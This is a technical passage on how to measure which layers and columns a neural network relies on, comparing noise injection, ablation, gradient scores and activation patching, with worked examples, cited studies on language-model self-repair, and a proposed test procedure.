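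Scaling weight noise doesn't necessarily change the ranking. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) added noise to one layer of AlexNet at a time, in proportion to the spread of that layer's weights. They measured performance as the share of pictures for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses, which was 79.1% without noise. Noise as strong as the weights' spread lowered performance by less than 6% in any layer after the second, and noise in the earliest layers lowered it most. VGG-16, a deeper classifier, followed the same general pattern, but noise of this strength in its second layer lowered performance by only 3.6%.

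Cheney and colleagues also set random weights to zero. Removing all the weights in any layer of AlexNet reduced performance to chance. Removing half of them lowered performance to 26.9% for the first convolutional layer and 60.7% for the second, but it stayed above 70% for the other three convolutional layers. Removing 80% of the weights in either of the first two fully connected layers lowered performance by less than 5%. The network had been trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units in those layers, so it had already learned to work with missing inputs.

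#### Activation noise in each layer

Maksimov and colleagues tested activation noise without scaling it. In digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 20 units, noise added after the sigmoid did the most harm in the first hidden layer and the least in the last. Adding additive noise before the sigmoid changed this order, so even moving the injection point slightly can alter a ranking.

The researchers attribute the harm from noise in early layers to the weights that follow. A layer's weights multiply the noise variance by the number of incoming units times the mean squared weight. This factor was between 13 and 24 for each set of weights after the first hidden layer. However, it leaves out the sigmoid, which cuts the variance of weak noise at least 16-fold because its slope never exceeds 0.25.

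In a wider network, with hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 units, noise in the first hidden layer did the most harm. Growing noise can't fully explain that result. The weights into the second and third hidden layers multiplied noise variance by 8.9 and 5.1, but after the sigmoid, weak noise would keep at most 56% of the variance it had entering the second layer and 32% of what it had entering the third. The first layer's activations may vary less, which would make the same noise stronger relative to the signal. Repeating the test with scaled noise would show whether they do.

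### Layer-by-layer tests in small classifiers

Borras and colleagues ran more than 490,000 experiments on noise in different layers. They used a network with three fully connected layers, the small convolutional network LeNet-5, and a convolutional network for speech. The data came from four image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and one dataset of spoken commands. They counted steps such as ReLU and batch normalization as separate layers and used the midpoint of a fitted logistic curve to measure each layer's noise tolerance.

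#### Noise during training

Some experiments added noise only when testing the finished network, while others also added it during training. Training with noise let the network tolerate much more of it. When every layer received noise at once, LeNet-5 with batch normalization tolerated a standard deviation of 0.20 on CIFAR-10 after training without noise and 1.95 after training with it. Without batch normalization, the figures were 0.25 and 1.62.

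Training with noise produces a different network, whose noise tolerances don't describe the original one. To find out what an existing network relies on, the experimenter should add noise only after training, as APS does.

#### Batch normalization

When noise was added only at test time, networks without batch normalization tolerated more additive noise in all ten combinations of network and task. For example, the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 tolerated a noise level of 1.63 without batch normalization and 0.33 with it. But the noise was not scaled to the size of the activations. Batch normalization keeps activations at a variance of about 1, while activations in other networks can be much larger, so the difference may reflect only the size of the activations.

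When the networks were trained with noise, batch normalization raised LeNet-5's tolerance on all four image tasks but lowered the fully connected network's tolerance on all five tasks. Klein attributes the losses to batch normalization cancelling the growth in activations that would otherwise protect a network from unscaled noise. This happens only at the normalization step, so a convolutional or fully connected layer can still produce large activations just before it. Noise injected there therefore does less damage than noise injected after normalization.

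#### Fragile ends, with exceptions

In LeNet-5 with batch normalization, the first and last layers tolerated less noise than those in the middle. Without it, tolerance was again low near the input, rose in the middle and then fell, but the last two layers were the most tolerant of all. Borras and colleagues explain that the output has only ten units, so it receives less noise in total, and that the many weights just before it can produce large activations even if each weight is small. Neither reason concerns how much the network needs its output layer, which it cannot work without.

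In networks trained with multiplicative noise and batch normalization, some layers withstood noise with a standard deviation of $10^{10}$ while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The activations had split into a group near zero and a group of very large values. Multiplying zero by any number gives zero, so later layers could still tell the groups apart and use them as a yes-or-no signal. Ranking layers by noise tolerance would place these among the layers the network relies on least, even though the signal still passed through them.

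#### Repeating the fragile layers

Borras and colleagues also tested whether their measurements were useful in practice. Running a noisy layer $n$ times and averaging the results divides the noise variance by $n$. They added noise to every layer, at the level that halved performance, and compared two ways of dividing the same number of runs among the layers. One ran every layer twice. The other gave each layer a number of runs proportional to $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the standard deviation of the noise it tolerated, rounded to keep the total the same.

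| Task and network | Batch normalization | Accuracy, two runs per layer | Accuracy, more runs for fragile layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Yes | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected | No | 68.2% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Yes | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | No | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | Yes | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | No | 57.2% | 62.4% |

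Accuracy rose in all six cases without retraining. The largest gain was from 68.2% to 87.1%. For that case, Klein lists eight runs for the first of the network's eight layers, two for the third and one for each of the others.

If the damage from different layers adds up, allocating runs in proportion to $1/\mu$ minimizes the total. The total is proportional to $\sum_i \Lambda_i/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of runs for layer $i$. For a fixed total number of runs, this sum is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\Lambda_i}$, which equals $1/\mu_i$. For example, if two layers have $\mu$ values of 0.25 and 1, their precisions $\Lambda$ are 16 and 1. Splitting ten runs equally gives a sum of 17/5, or 3.4, while splitting them eight to two gives 16/8 + 1/2, or 2.5.

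The test confirms that tolerances measured one layer at a time predict where noise does the most damage when it is present everywhere, but not that the fragile layers do more of the computation. In the chain example, the same rule would give the single unit ten times as many runs as the layer of 100 copies, which would be the right way to reduce noise even though both layers are indispensable. The test also compared this rule only with equal runs for every layer, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a simpler rule would achieve, such as always repeating the first layer.

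Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared two rankings of layers in language models given text with errors such as typos. They ranked layers by how much the errors changed their activations, and then by how well restoring a layer's clean activations recovered the original prediction. In the two models that passed their quality check, the rankings were nearly opposite, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Typos aren't the same as random noise added inside a network, but the result shows that a layer's sensitivity can be a poor guide to its causal influence.

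### Networks with residual connections

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the signal can bypass the block. This is standard in transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes each transformer layer as adding two terms to a running sum, the residual stream:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

The term $a_l$ comes from attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and $m_l$ comes from a small fully connected network.

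"Noise in layer $l$" can now mean noise in what the layer adds or noise in the stream, which also holds everything earlier layers added. Suppose the stream has a variance of 100 and one block adds a term with a variance of 1. Scaled noise with $\sigma^2 = 1$ then has a variance of 1 in the block's output and 100 in the stream. If the two noises enter at the same point, the stream's critical precision is 100 times the block's, so the two kinds of site can't be compared directly in one ranking.

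Residual connections also weaken the effect of depth. Yang (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, showed that in networks with random weights, residual connections replace the exponential growth of small differences with slower growth, often a power of the depth. Doubling the depth turns a tenfold increase into a hundredfold one if growth is exponential, but only a twentyfold one if growth is proportional to depth.

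*Chaos in reason* (2026) explains how a disturbance can persist in a transformer. The residual connection carries it forward, while normalization before each block limits the size of what the block receives. But later blocks can cancel it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a fixed vector to a language model's residual stream and found that the disturbance in that direction decayed exponentially over the following layers.

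*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (Yu and Tomasi, 2019) compared image classifiers with and without residual connections. It used a score that is 1 when a block passes signal and random noise equally well, and lower when the block passes noise better than signal. One residual block scored 0.20, and the matching plain block scored 0.00000027. The plain block's score is so close to zero that it probably has some cause other than poor transmission of the signal. The score measures signal by the effect of enlarging the input, and batch normalization cancels that effect if it calculates its averages from the current inputs. A plain block could then score almost zero however well it carried the image.

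In tests, transformers only partly follow the pattern of fragile first and last layers. *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026) simulated analog noise in one weight matrix of GPT-2-small at a time and measured the rise in perplexity, a score that increases as the model gets worse at predicting text. The end of the network was fragile, as in convolutional networks. Noise in the final output layer raised perplexity by 6.4, and noise in the matrix that produces the last block's attention output raised it by 7.3. But the largest rise, 33.1, came from inside the network, from noise in the corresponding matrix in the first block.

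*NeuroSim V1.5* (2025) found that simulated hardware noise caused similar errors throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, but uneven errors in a vision transformer, where attention layers were more sensitive. Sensitivity also varies within a transformer layer. In *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026), the model's error rose faster than in proportion to scaled noise added just before the last matrix of the fully connected part, but close to proportionally when the noise was added just before the attention output matrix. A ranking of transformer layers should therefore specify where in each layer the noise was added.

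### A procedure for comparing layers

Before ranking layers, the experimenter has to decide what to hold equal. Equal noise per unit puts more total noise into a wide layer, while equal noise per layer spreads the same total more thinly. Neither choice is correct for every purpose, so it is best to report both:

1. Choose comparable sites, such as the activations just after each ReLU. In a residual network, use either block outputs or the stream throughout.
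2. Add noise only after training, scaled to each unit's own variance, and find the critical noise level $\sigma^2$ for every layer using the same target score. This gives the ranking for noise per unit.
3. Multiply each $\sigma^2$ by the number of activations that received independent noise. This gives the ranking for total noise per layer, without any further games.
4. Keep only the differences that have the same direction in both rankings and are larger than the measurement error.

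For example, suppose that three layers give these results:

| Layer | Activations | Critical noise per unit | Critical noise for the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 0.02 | 4 |
| C | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |

B is the most fragile layer per unit, but A is the most fragile in total. The experimenter can report that C tolerates more noise than A or B, but can't say which of those two is more fragile.

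Each position in a convolutional layer's feature maps counts as a separate unit because it receives its own noise. Twelve feature maps of 20 by 20 positions have 4,800 activations, nearly 19 times as many as a fully connected layer of 256 units. The choice between noise per unit and noise per layer can therefore easily reverse the ranking of two such layers.

A ranking can survive this check and still reflect copying. In the chain example, the layer of copies tolerates 100 times as much noise per unit as the single unit does, and 10,000 times as much in total. To test for this, the experimenter can use noise with the same correlations as the activations. One way is to record the layer's activations on two randomly chosen screens, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and add a multiple of their difference:

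$$\delta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\,\big(h(s_1)-h(s_2)\big)$$

Each unit still receives noise whose variance is $\sigma^2$ times its own, but identical copies now receive identical noise, which averaging can't remove. Both layers in the chain then have a critical noise level of 0.25. If the gap between the critical noise levels of two layers in a real network shrinks sharply under this noise, much of the original gap came from how their units were correlated.

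## When noise sensitivity misleads about which part does the work

Comparing columns within one layer avoids most of the problems of ranking layers, but a column's share is still easy to misread. The test measures sensitivity to noise, which Rusu and colleagues interpret as responsibility. A column's sensitivity can differ from its responsibility in at least four ways, and a small example of each shows by how much.

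The examples use a game with two moves. The network combines one activation from each column, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into a number $y$, and moves up if $y$ is positive and down if it is negative. Signals are normally distributed with mean zero unless stated otherwise. Two such signals with correlation $\rho$ differ in sign on a proportion $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of screens. Removing a column means setting its activation to zero, and the damage is the proportion of moves that change.

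### Two columns with the same signal

Suppose both columns carry the ball's height, $s$, and the network averages them:

$$y = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \qquad x_1 = x_2 = s$$

The columns have equal weights and variances, so each has an APS of 0.50. Removing either column leaves $y = s/2$, which has the same sign as $s$ on every screen, so no move changes. The network loses all information about $s$ only if both are removed.

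Now suppose the columns carry two unrelated signals with equal variances, and $y = x_1 + x_2$. The shares are again 0.50 each, but removing either column changes 25% of the moves. APS gives the same result for a network that needs both columns and for one that could lose either one.

Noise affects a redundant column's share because it adds false information, whereas removal only takes information away. If the noise in column 1 of the averaging network has twice the signal's standard deviation, the output is $y = s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random and as strong as $s$. The output has the wrong sign on 25% of screens, even though column 2 still holds a perfect copy of $s$.

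*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from another input. When components are redundant, patching any one of them can flip a decision even though removing any one would not. In the averaging network, if $s$ is 1, replacing $x_1$ with −3 changes $y$ to −1, while removing $x_1$ gives a $y$ of 0.5.

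*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that corrupting a component in a clean run tests whether its activation was necessary, while restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it was sufficient. The word "necessary" needs care here, because the averaging network can work without column 1 even though badly wrong values in that column would spoil its output.

Removing each column in turn and then both together tests for redundancy. If only the joint removal hurts performance much, the columns duplicate each other. Such duplication is plausible in a progressive network because every column receives the same screen as input, so the final column may learn a feature that column 1 already supplies.

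### A column that only cancels interference

Suppose column 1 responds to both the ball's height, $s$, and the brightness of the background, $c$, while column 2 responds only to the brightness:

$$x_1 = s + c, \qquad x_2 = c, \qquad y = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

If $s$ has a variance of 1 and $c$ has a variance of 9, the two activations have variances of 10 and 9. Column 2 carries no information about the ball, but its share is 9/19, or about 0.47.

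Column 2 is still useful. Without it, $y$ is $s + c$, and 40% of the moves change. Removing it and adding noise to it both show that the network depends on it, but this doesn't mean that nearly half of what the network detects about the ball comes from there. Column 2's share of the sensitivity depends on how strong the interference is. The share would be 0.33 if $c$ had a variance of 1 and 0.50 if it had a variance of 99, but $y$ would be the same in every case.

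One way to detect this is to fit a linear model that predicts the ball's height from the activations. Column 2 alone explains none of the variance in height, column 1 alone explains 10%, and the two together explain all of it. This method requires the experimenter to guess which signal matters, unlike a noise test on both columns at once, which is described at the end of this section.

### Units that hardly ever change

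APS adds no noise to a unit whose output never changes, even if the network depends on that output. Suppose column 1 outputs the ball's height, $x_1$, which has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, and a unit in column 2 always outputs $x_2 = 5$. The network computes $y = x_1 - x_2$ and moves up when $y$ is positive, which happens when the ball is above its average height. Column 1's share is 1 and column 2's is 0. But if the experimenter sets column 2 to zero, $y$ is positive on almost every screen, so the network almost always moves up and about half of its moves are wrong. Replacing the unit's output with its mean would also miss this, because the output already equals its mean.

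A similar problem affects units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on one screen in a thousand, just before the ball reaches the edge, and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is only 0.32, and with $\sigma = 1$ the noise has the same standard deviation. The noise would have to be 16 standard deviations from zero to cover even half the gap between 0 and 10, so it is too small to hide or imitate the event. The unit could decide the outcome of many rallies and still have almost no effect on its column's share.

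An experimenter can find such units by recording each unit's mean, variance and proportion of non-zero outputs during play without added noise, then setting the outputs of the low-variance units to zero. Source columns are likely to contain some of these units because they were trained on other games.

### Values that never occur in play

Noise added after a ReLU can make an activation negative, which never happens in normal play. Suppose a unit in column 1 has the activation $h$, and a later part of the network computes

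$$y = h - 10\,\text{ReLU}(-h)$$

In normal play $h$ is never below zero, so the second term is always zero, and nothing in training pushed the weight of 10 down. But if $h$ is 0 and the noise is −0.1, $y$ becomes −1.1, which is 11 times the noise's usual effect.

If the unit is silent on half the screens and far above zero on the rest, the average squared error in $y$ is 31 times the noise variance. For a unit in column 2 with the same activations but no such hidden route, the error would equal the noise variance. If performance depends on the average squared error, column 1's share is 31/32, or 0.97, although the two columns contribute equally in normal play.

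The simplest check is to set negative values back to zero after adding the noise, which returns both shares to 0.50. AFS also gives 0.50 in this example, because standard software treats the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero as zero. A large gap between APS and AFS can therefore indicate a hidden route.

#### Evidence from language models

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a model's input. One added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key words (the vectors that represent them), using a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The other replaced the key words with similar ones, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced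 a clear peak in importance around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one produced by replacing words, which hardly stood out.

They looked for the cause in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Attention heads move information between words, and three of them copy the right name to the output. On clean sentences, these three gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping a name kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles, while noise split the attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. They then restored the heads that normally direct this copying. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the model's preference for the right name returned to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise.

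The noise therefore disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks word replacement gave the sharper peak. They also added very strong noise at the input, so their results show that noise can disrupt a mechanism but don't establish whether it does so at APS's critical level.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that unnatural activations are common with other interventions too. Even mixing two natural activations can produce one. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the horizontal position from one and the vertical position from another can give a point 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless changes, which have no effect on later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate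 hidden pathways. The negative activation above is pernicious in this sense.

Distance from natural activations is a poor guide to which kind has occurred. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test sentence, and switching them off showed which of 1.4 million interventions had relied on them. They scored detection methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a true case above a false one (guessing scores 0.5). Among interventions that produced the expected pronoun, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46.

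A better method was to hold all later units within their ranges from normal runs and measure how much of the decision disappeared. It scored at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each unit stayed in range and just the combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one grammar task when the interventions had to avoid the model's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen studied interventions that steer a model to a chosen answer, so these rates don't apply to random noise. An APS experimenter could still use their method by recording every later unit's normal range, holding each unit within its range during the noise test, and seeing whether the critical noise level rises sharply.

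The network may also respond to the noise itself. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, 2026) added noise to eight models' activations on one of two sentences and asked each model which sentence had been disturbed. With strong enough noise, every model was right about 80% of the time or more. Each model could detect a range of noise levels at which it still answered at least 95% of simple comprehension questions correctly. Good task performance therefore doesn't guarantee that the network's internal state is normal.

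One remedy is to use more natural noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) measures how a layer's activations change together when the input changes, then generates Gaussian noise with the same correlations and compares it with uncorrelated noise of the same average variance. An APS experimenter could make the same comparison to find out whether a result depends on unnatural combinations of activations, but would still need to set negative values to zero.

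### Disturbing several parts at once

APS disturbs one site at a time, so it can't show how sites depend on each other. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) examined this problem in small transformers that reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each had 16 attention heads and four fully connected parts. Ye ranked these 20 components by the size of the gradients for their weights, then by how much accuracy fell when Ye replaced each component's output with its mean. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and −0.18 in one sorting run. AFS uses gradients for activations instead of weights, but it also estimates the effect of small changes while everything else stays intact.

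In the sorting networks, components with a much higher gradient rank than ablation rank looked dispensable. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye calls this 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio divides the joint loss by the average loss from removing one component. It should divide by the sum of the individual losses. Ye doesn't give the number removed together, but lists 35 such attention heads across ten runs. With 3.5 heads per run, the individual losses would add up to about 11 points, and the ratio would be about four. Another test removed only two components per run and lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, which is also about four times the expected sum.

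A fourfold excess is still large, but it varied widely between runs. In one run, removing the components together reduced accuracy from 73% to zero, although removing them one at a time slightly improved it on average. In another, removing each component alone lowered accuracy by 9 points, and removing them all together lowered it by 14, less than the sum for just two components. Redundancy is a natural explanation for the excess. Removing several early heads also gives later layers more unusual inputs, which could lower accuracy further.

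*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compares the effect of removing two blocks together with the sum of their separate effects. It tests GPT-2 small on completing a range of years, where the second year must be later than the first. Removing one early fully connected block lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.374, and removing another lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This excess suggests that the blocks' functions overlap. If the blocks only formed a chain, the excess would be negative, because removing the first would already take away part of the second's input.

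Restoring activations can produce the same pattern. When Zhang and Nanda restored three, five or ten neighbouring blocks of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large as when they restored the blocks one at a time and added up the effects.

#### Noise in one layer and in a block of layers

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used noise instead of removal, which makes their experiment the closest to APS. They gave language models documents and trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether each document had been in the model's training data. They then added noise and measured the probe's AUC.

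In Llama-3.1-8B, noise with 0.1 times the activations' standard deviation lowered the AUC by 0.001, both in layer 28 alone and in layers 25 to 31 together. Noise with 0.5 times the standard deviation, and so 25 times the variance, lowered it by 0.021 when added to the whole block. Yu and colleagues compare this loss with the 0.001 from the weaker noise in layer 28, and take the roughly 20-fold difference as evidence that the information is spread over the block. But the two losses come from different noise levels, and the loss of 0.021 is about as large as the probe's standard deviation between test splits, 0.019.

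Mistral-7B allows a fairer comparison. Adding noise of 0.1 to layers 14 to 22 lowered the AUC by 0.025, while adding it to layer 18 alone raised the AUC by 0.003. The comparison is still imperfect, because the first test disturbed nine layers instead of one and the AUC varied by 0.030 between splits.

Even a larger drop in the probe's accuracy would not show that the language model was affected, because the probe may lose information that the model never used. The probe may also keep information that the model can no longer use. APS avoids these problems by measuring the game score.

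### Self-repair

When part of a language model is removed, later parts often make up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair by replacing one attention head's output with its output on unrelated text. For example, if the head had directly added 0.5 to the score of the right next word, but replacing its output lowered that score by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

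Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization, which can give noise and removal opposite side effects. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so normalization scales up what remains. Adding independent noise tends to enlarge the stream, so normalization scales down the rest of the signal.

#### Backups that appear only after a removal

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for the components responsible for self-repair. In the name-copying task, removing GPT-2 small's three main copying heads lowered its margin for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increased their contributions. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the single removals did in total.

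A completely dormant backup can provably look identical to an irrelevant component if you measure only activations, gradients and single removals in the intact network. AFS relies only on such measurements. APS can't tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component either, since noise in the backup can't lower the score while the network isn't using it. If column 2 takes over only when column 1 stops producing output, column 2's share is zero.

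Their solution is to measure each component twice. If $z_M$ is the model's output after removing a set of components $M$, the score for component $u$ is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of main components, $\emptyset$ means that nothing has been removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the output. The first term is the effect of removing $u$ when the main components are gone, and the second is the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model. For a dormant backup, the first term is large and the second is near zero.

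This score identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing. They also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by another 0.57, which confirms that the backups were making up part of the loss.

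#### Repair without a switch

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much self-repair happens without a backup component switching on. Suppose a core component adds 4 to the output, and a later component that reads the core's signal subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Removing the core removes both effects, so the output falls by 3 instead of 4. The 1 unit of apparent repair comes from the later component losing its input. They call a component that always opposes the core in this way a counterweight.

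They tested this idea by changing the core's signal gradually. Their dose, $\lambda$, is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and −1 when its signal is reversed. They found that a later component's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. Across four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 components had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses between them, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. In the name-copying task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

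The main experiments covered one task and one word of output, and the relationship was a straight line only between normal and fully reversed signals. Within that range, this account gives reason to doubt that the backups are dormant. Measuring only before and after a removal gives two points, which fit a sudden switch as well as a straight line. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups responded more strongly when more of the main heads were removed, which fits a gradual response.

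A counterweight partly cancels the noise that APS adds to the core. The noise reaches the output both directly and through the counterweight, so in the example its standard deviation there is three times the original instead of four times. Like removal, APS measures the core's net effect, and neither test shows how much of the core's direct effect the counterweight cancelled.

### What a defender of APS can say

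Some of these failures look less serious when removal is judged by the same standard. Removing one of two identical columns does no damage, so single removals would suggest that neither matters. The APS shares of 0.50 at least show that the network uses both. In the cancellation example, the network does need column 2, as APS indicates. The constant unit contains no information about the current screen, and its output could be moved into the next layer's bias without changing the network's output. Leaving it out is reasonable if the goal is to find which learned features respond to the game.

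Removal can also create activations that never occur in play. If a unit has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, setting it to zero moves it five standard deviations from its mean. Noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ moves it by less than one standard deviation 95% of the time. Ahmad and colleagues criticise zero and mean ablation because the strength of the disturbance depends on the input. A noise sweep lets the experimenter set that strength.

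Most of the evidence also comes from transformers, whose residual connections give signals many ways around a damaged part. The Atari networks had four hidden layers per column and may have had fewer backups. But a trainable column that sees the same screen as a frozen one could easily duplicate its features, and nobody has tested how common this is in these networks.

These replies justify using APS to measure how much the network's play depends on a column's activations being accurate, but not concluding that a column with a share of 0.50 does half of the network's computation. The published agreement between APS and AFS doesn't justify that conclusion either, because AFS gives exactly the same shares as APS in the redundancy, cancellation and constant-unit examples.

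### Testing two columns together

The obvious pairwise test, adding independent noise to both columns at once, does not detect copies that the network averages. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in one copy gives the output an error variance of $\sigma^2/4$. With noise in both, the error variance is $\sigma^2/2$, the sum of the two separate effects, just as it would be if the columns carried unrelated signals.

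Noise taken from recorded activations works better. As in the procedure for ranking layers, it is a scaled difference between the activations on two random screens, but here the experimenter uses the same two screens for both columns. The noise then varies between the columns in the same way as their signals do. In the linear model, with weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, noise in both columns gives the output an error variance of $\sigma^2\,\text{Var}(y)$. This includes the joint part of the variance that ordinary APS leaves out. Comparing the joint critical precision, $\Lambda_{12}$, with the sum of the single ones gives

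$$R = \frac{\Lambda_{12}}{\Lambda_1 + \Lambda_2} = \frac{\text{Var}(y)}{a_1^2v_1 + a_2^2v_2}$$

The ratio is 1 for unrelated columns, 2 for equally weighted copies and close to 0 for columns that mostly cancel.

| Example | APS, columns 1 and 2 | Moves changed by removing column 1 | Moves changed by removing column 2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated signals | 0.50, 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Averaged copies | 0.50, 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 2 |
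| Cancellation | 0.53, 0.47 | 50% | 40% | 0.05 |
| Constant unit | 1, 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Noise alone can't tell a constant that the network needs from a column that it ignores, because both give shares of 1 and 0 and an $R$ of 1. A full test of one layer therefore combines noise with removal:

1. Find $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ with the recorded noise, using the same target score for both columns. Set any negative activations back to zero.
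2. Add the noise to both columns, always from the same pair of screens, and find $\Lambda_{12}$ and $R$.
3. Set the layer to zero in column 1, then in column 2, then in both, and record each score. Using zero instead of the mean also reveals constants that the network needs.
4. With column 1 removed, repeat the noise test on column 2, and then the reverse. If $\Lambda_2$ rises from almost zero, column 2 was a backup. If removing column 1 already takes the score below the target, skip this test, because the network can't do without that column.
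5. Use the bootstrap to put an interval around $R$ and around each change in precision.

With 100 games near each crossing and the game-to-game variation assumed earlier, each precision has an error of about 12% and $R$ has an error of about 15%, which is small enough to tell a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 1. With ten games, the error in $R$ is nearly 50%, which is too large to tell them apart. Real layers will often give values between 1 and 2, because columns may share some features and not others.

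For a two-column network with four hidden layers, the ordinary test needs eight noise curves. Testing each layer's pair of columns adds four joint curves and up to eight with one column removed, for a total of at most 20. Testing all 28 pairs of sites would take 28 joint curves instead of four. If an experimenter can't run the full test in every layer, the joint noise test is most useful where the columns have similar shares, and the test with one column removed is most useful where one column seems to do everything, because a backup would be hidden there.

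## Choosing a measure and checking the result

APS is suited to comparing how accurately a network needs the signals from different columns at the same depth. Researchers often call any score of this sort "importance", but other common scores measure different things, and a part can rank high on one and low on another.

| Measure | What the experimenter does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (APS) | Adds random errors to a signal | How precisely must this signal be kept? |
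| Ablation | Removes or bypasses a part | Can the trained network do without it? |
| Gradients (AFS) | Calculates a rate of change | What would a tiny change do? |
| Update size | Fine-tunes the network and measures how far the weights move | Where does new learning go? |
| Retraining | Trains a new network without the part | Could the network have managed otherwise? |

### When two measures give opposite rankings

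Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compared ablation with update size in 17 language models. They call a layer's ablation score its necessity, $N_l$, and its update size its plasticity, $P_l$:

$$N_l = \mathcal{L}(M_{\setminus l}) - \mathcal{L}(M), \qquad P_l = \|\Delta W_l\|_F$$

Necessity is how much bypassing layer $l$ raises the model's loss, or prediction error. Plasticity is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the layer's weights during fine-tuning. The main experiments fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them. Abbes and colleagues ranked each model's layers by both scores on up to ten tasks and averaged the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are reversed.

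Ten of the models were transformers. Most of the others were Mamba-style models, which carry information forward in a running memory instead of using attention to look back at earlier words.

| Models | Parameters (billions) | Correlation of necessity and plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, five transformers | 0.6–14 | −0.47 to −0.06 |
| Llama 3, three transformers | 1–8 | −0.74 to −0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, transformers | 32 and 70 | +0.07 and +0.01 |
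| Mamba, four models | 0.13–2.8 | +0.22 to +0.28 |
| RWKV6, another design with a running memory | 3 | +0.54 |
| Falcon-Mamba | 7 | −0.02 |
| Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba and attention | 2.7 | +0.05 |

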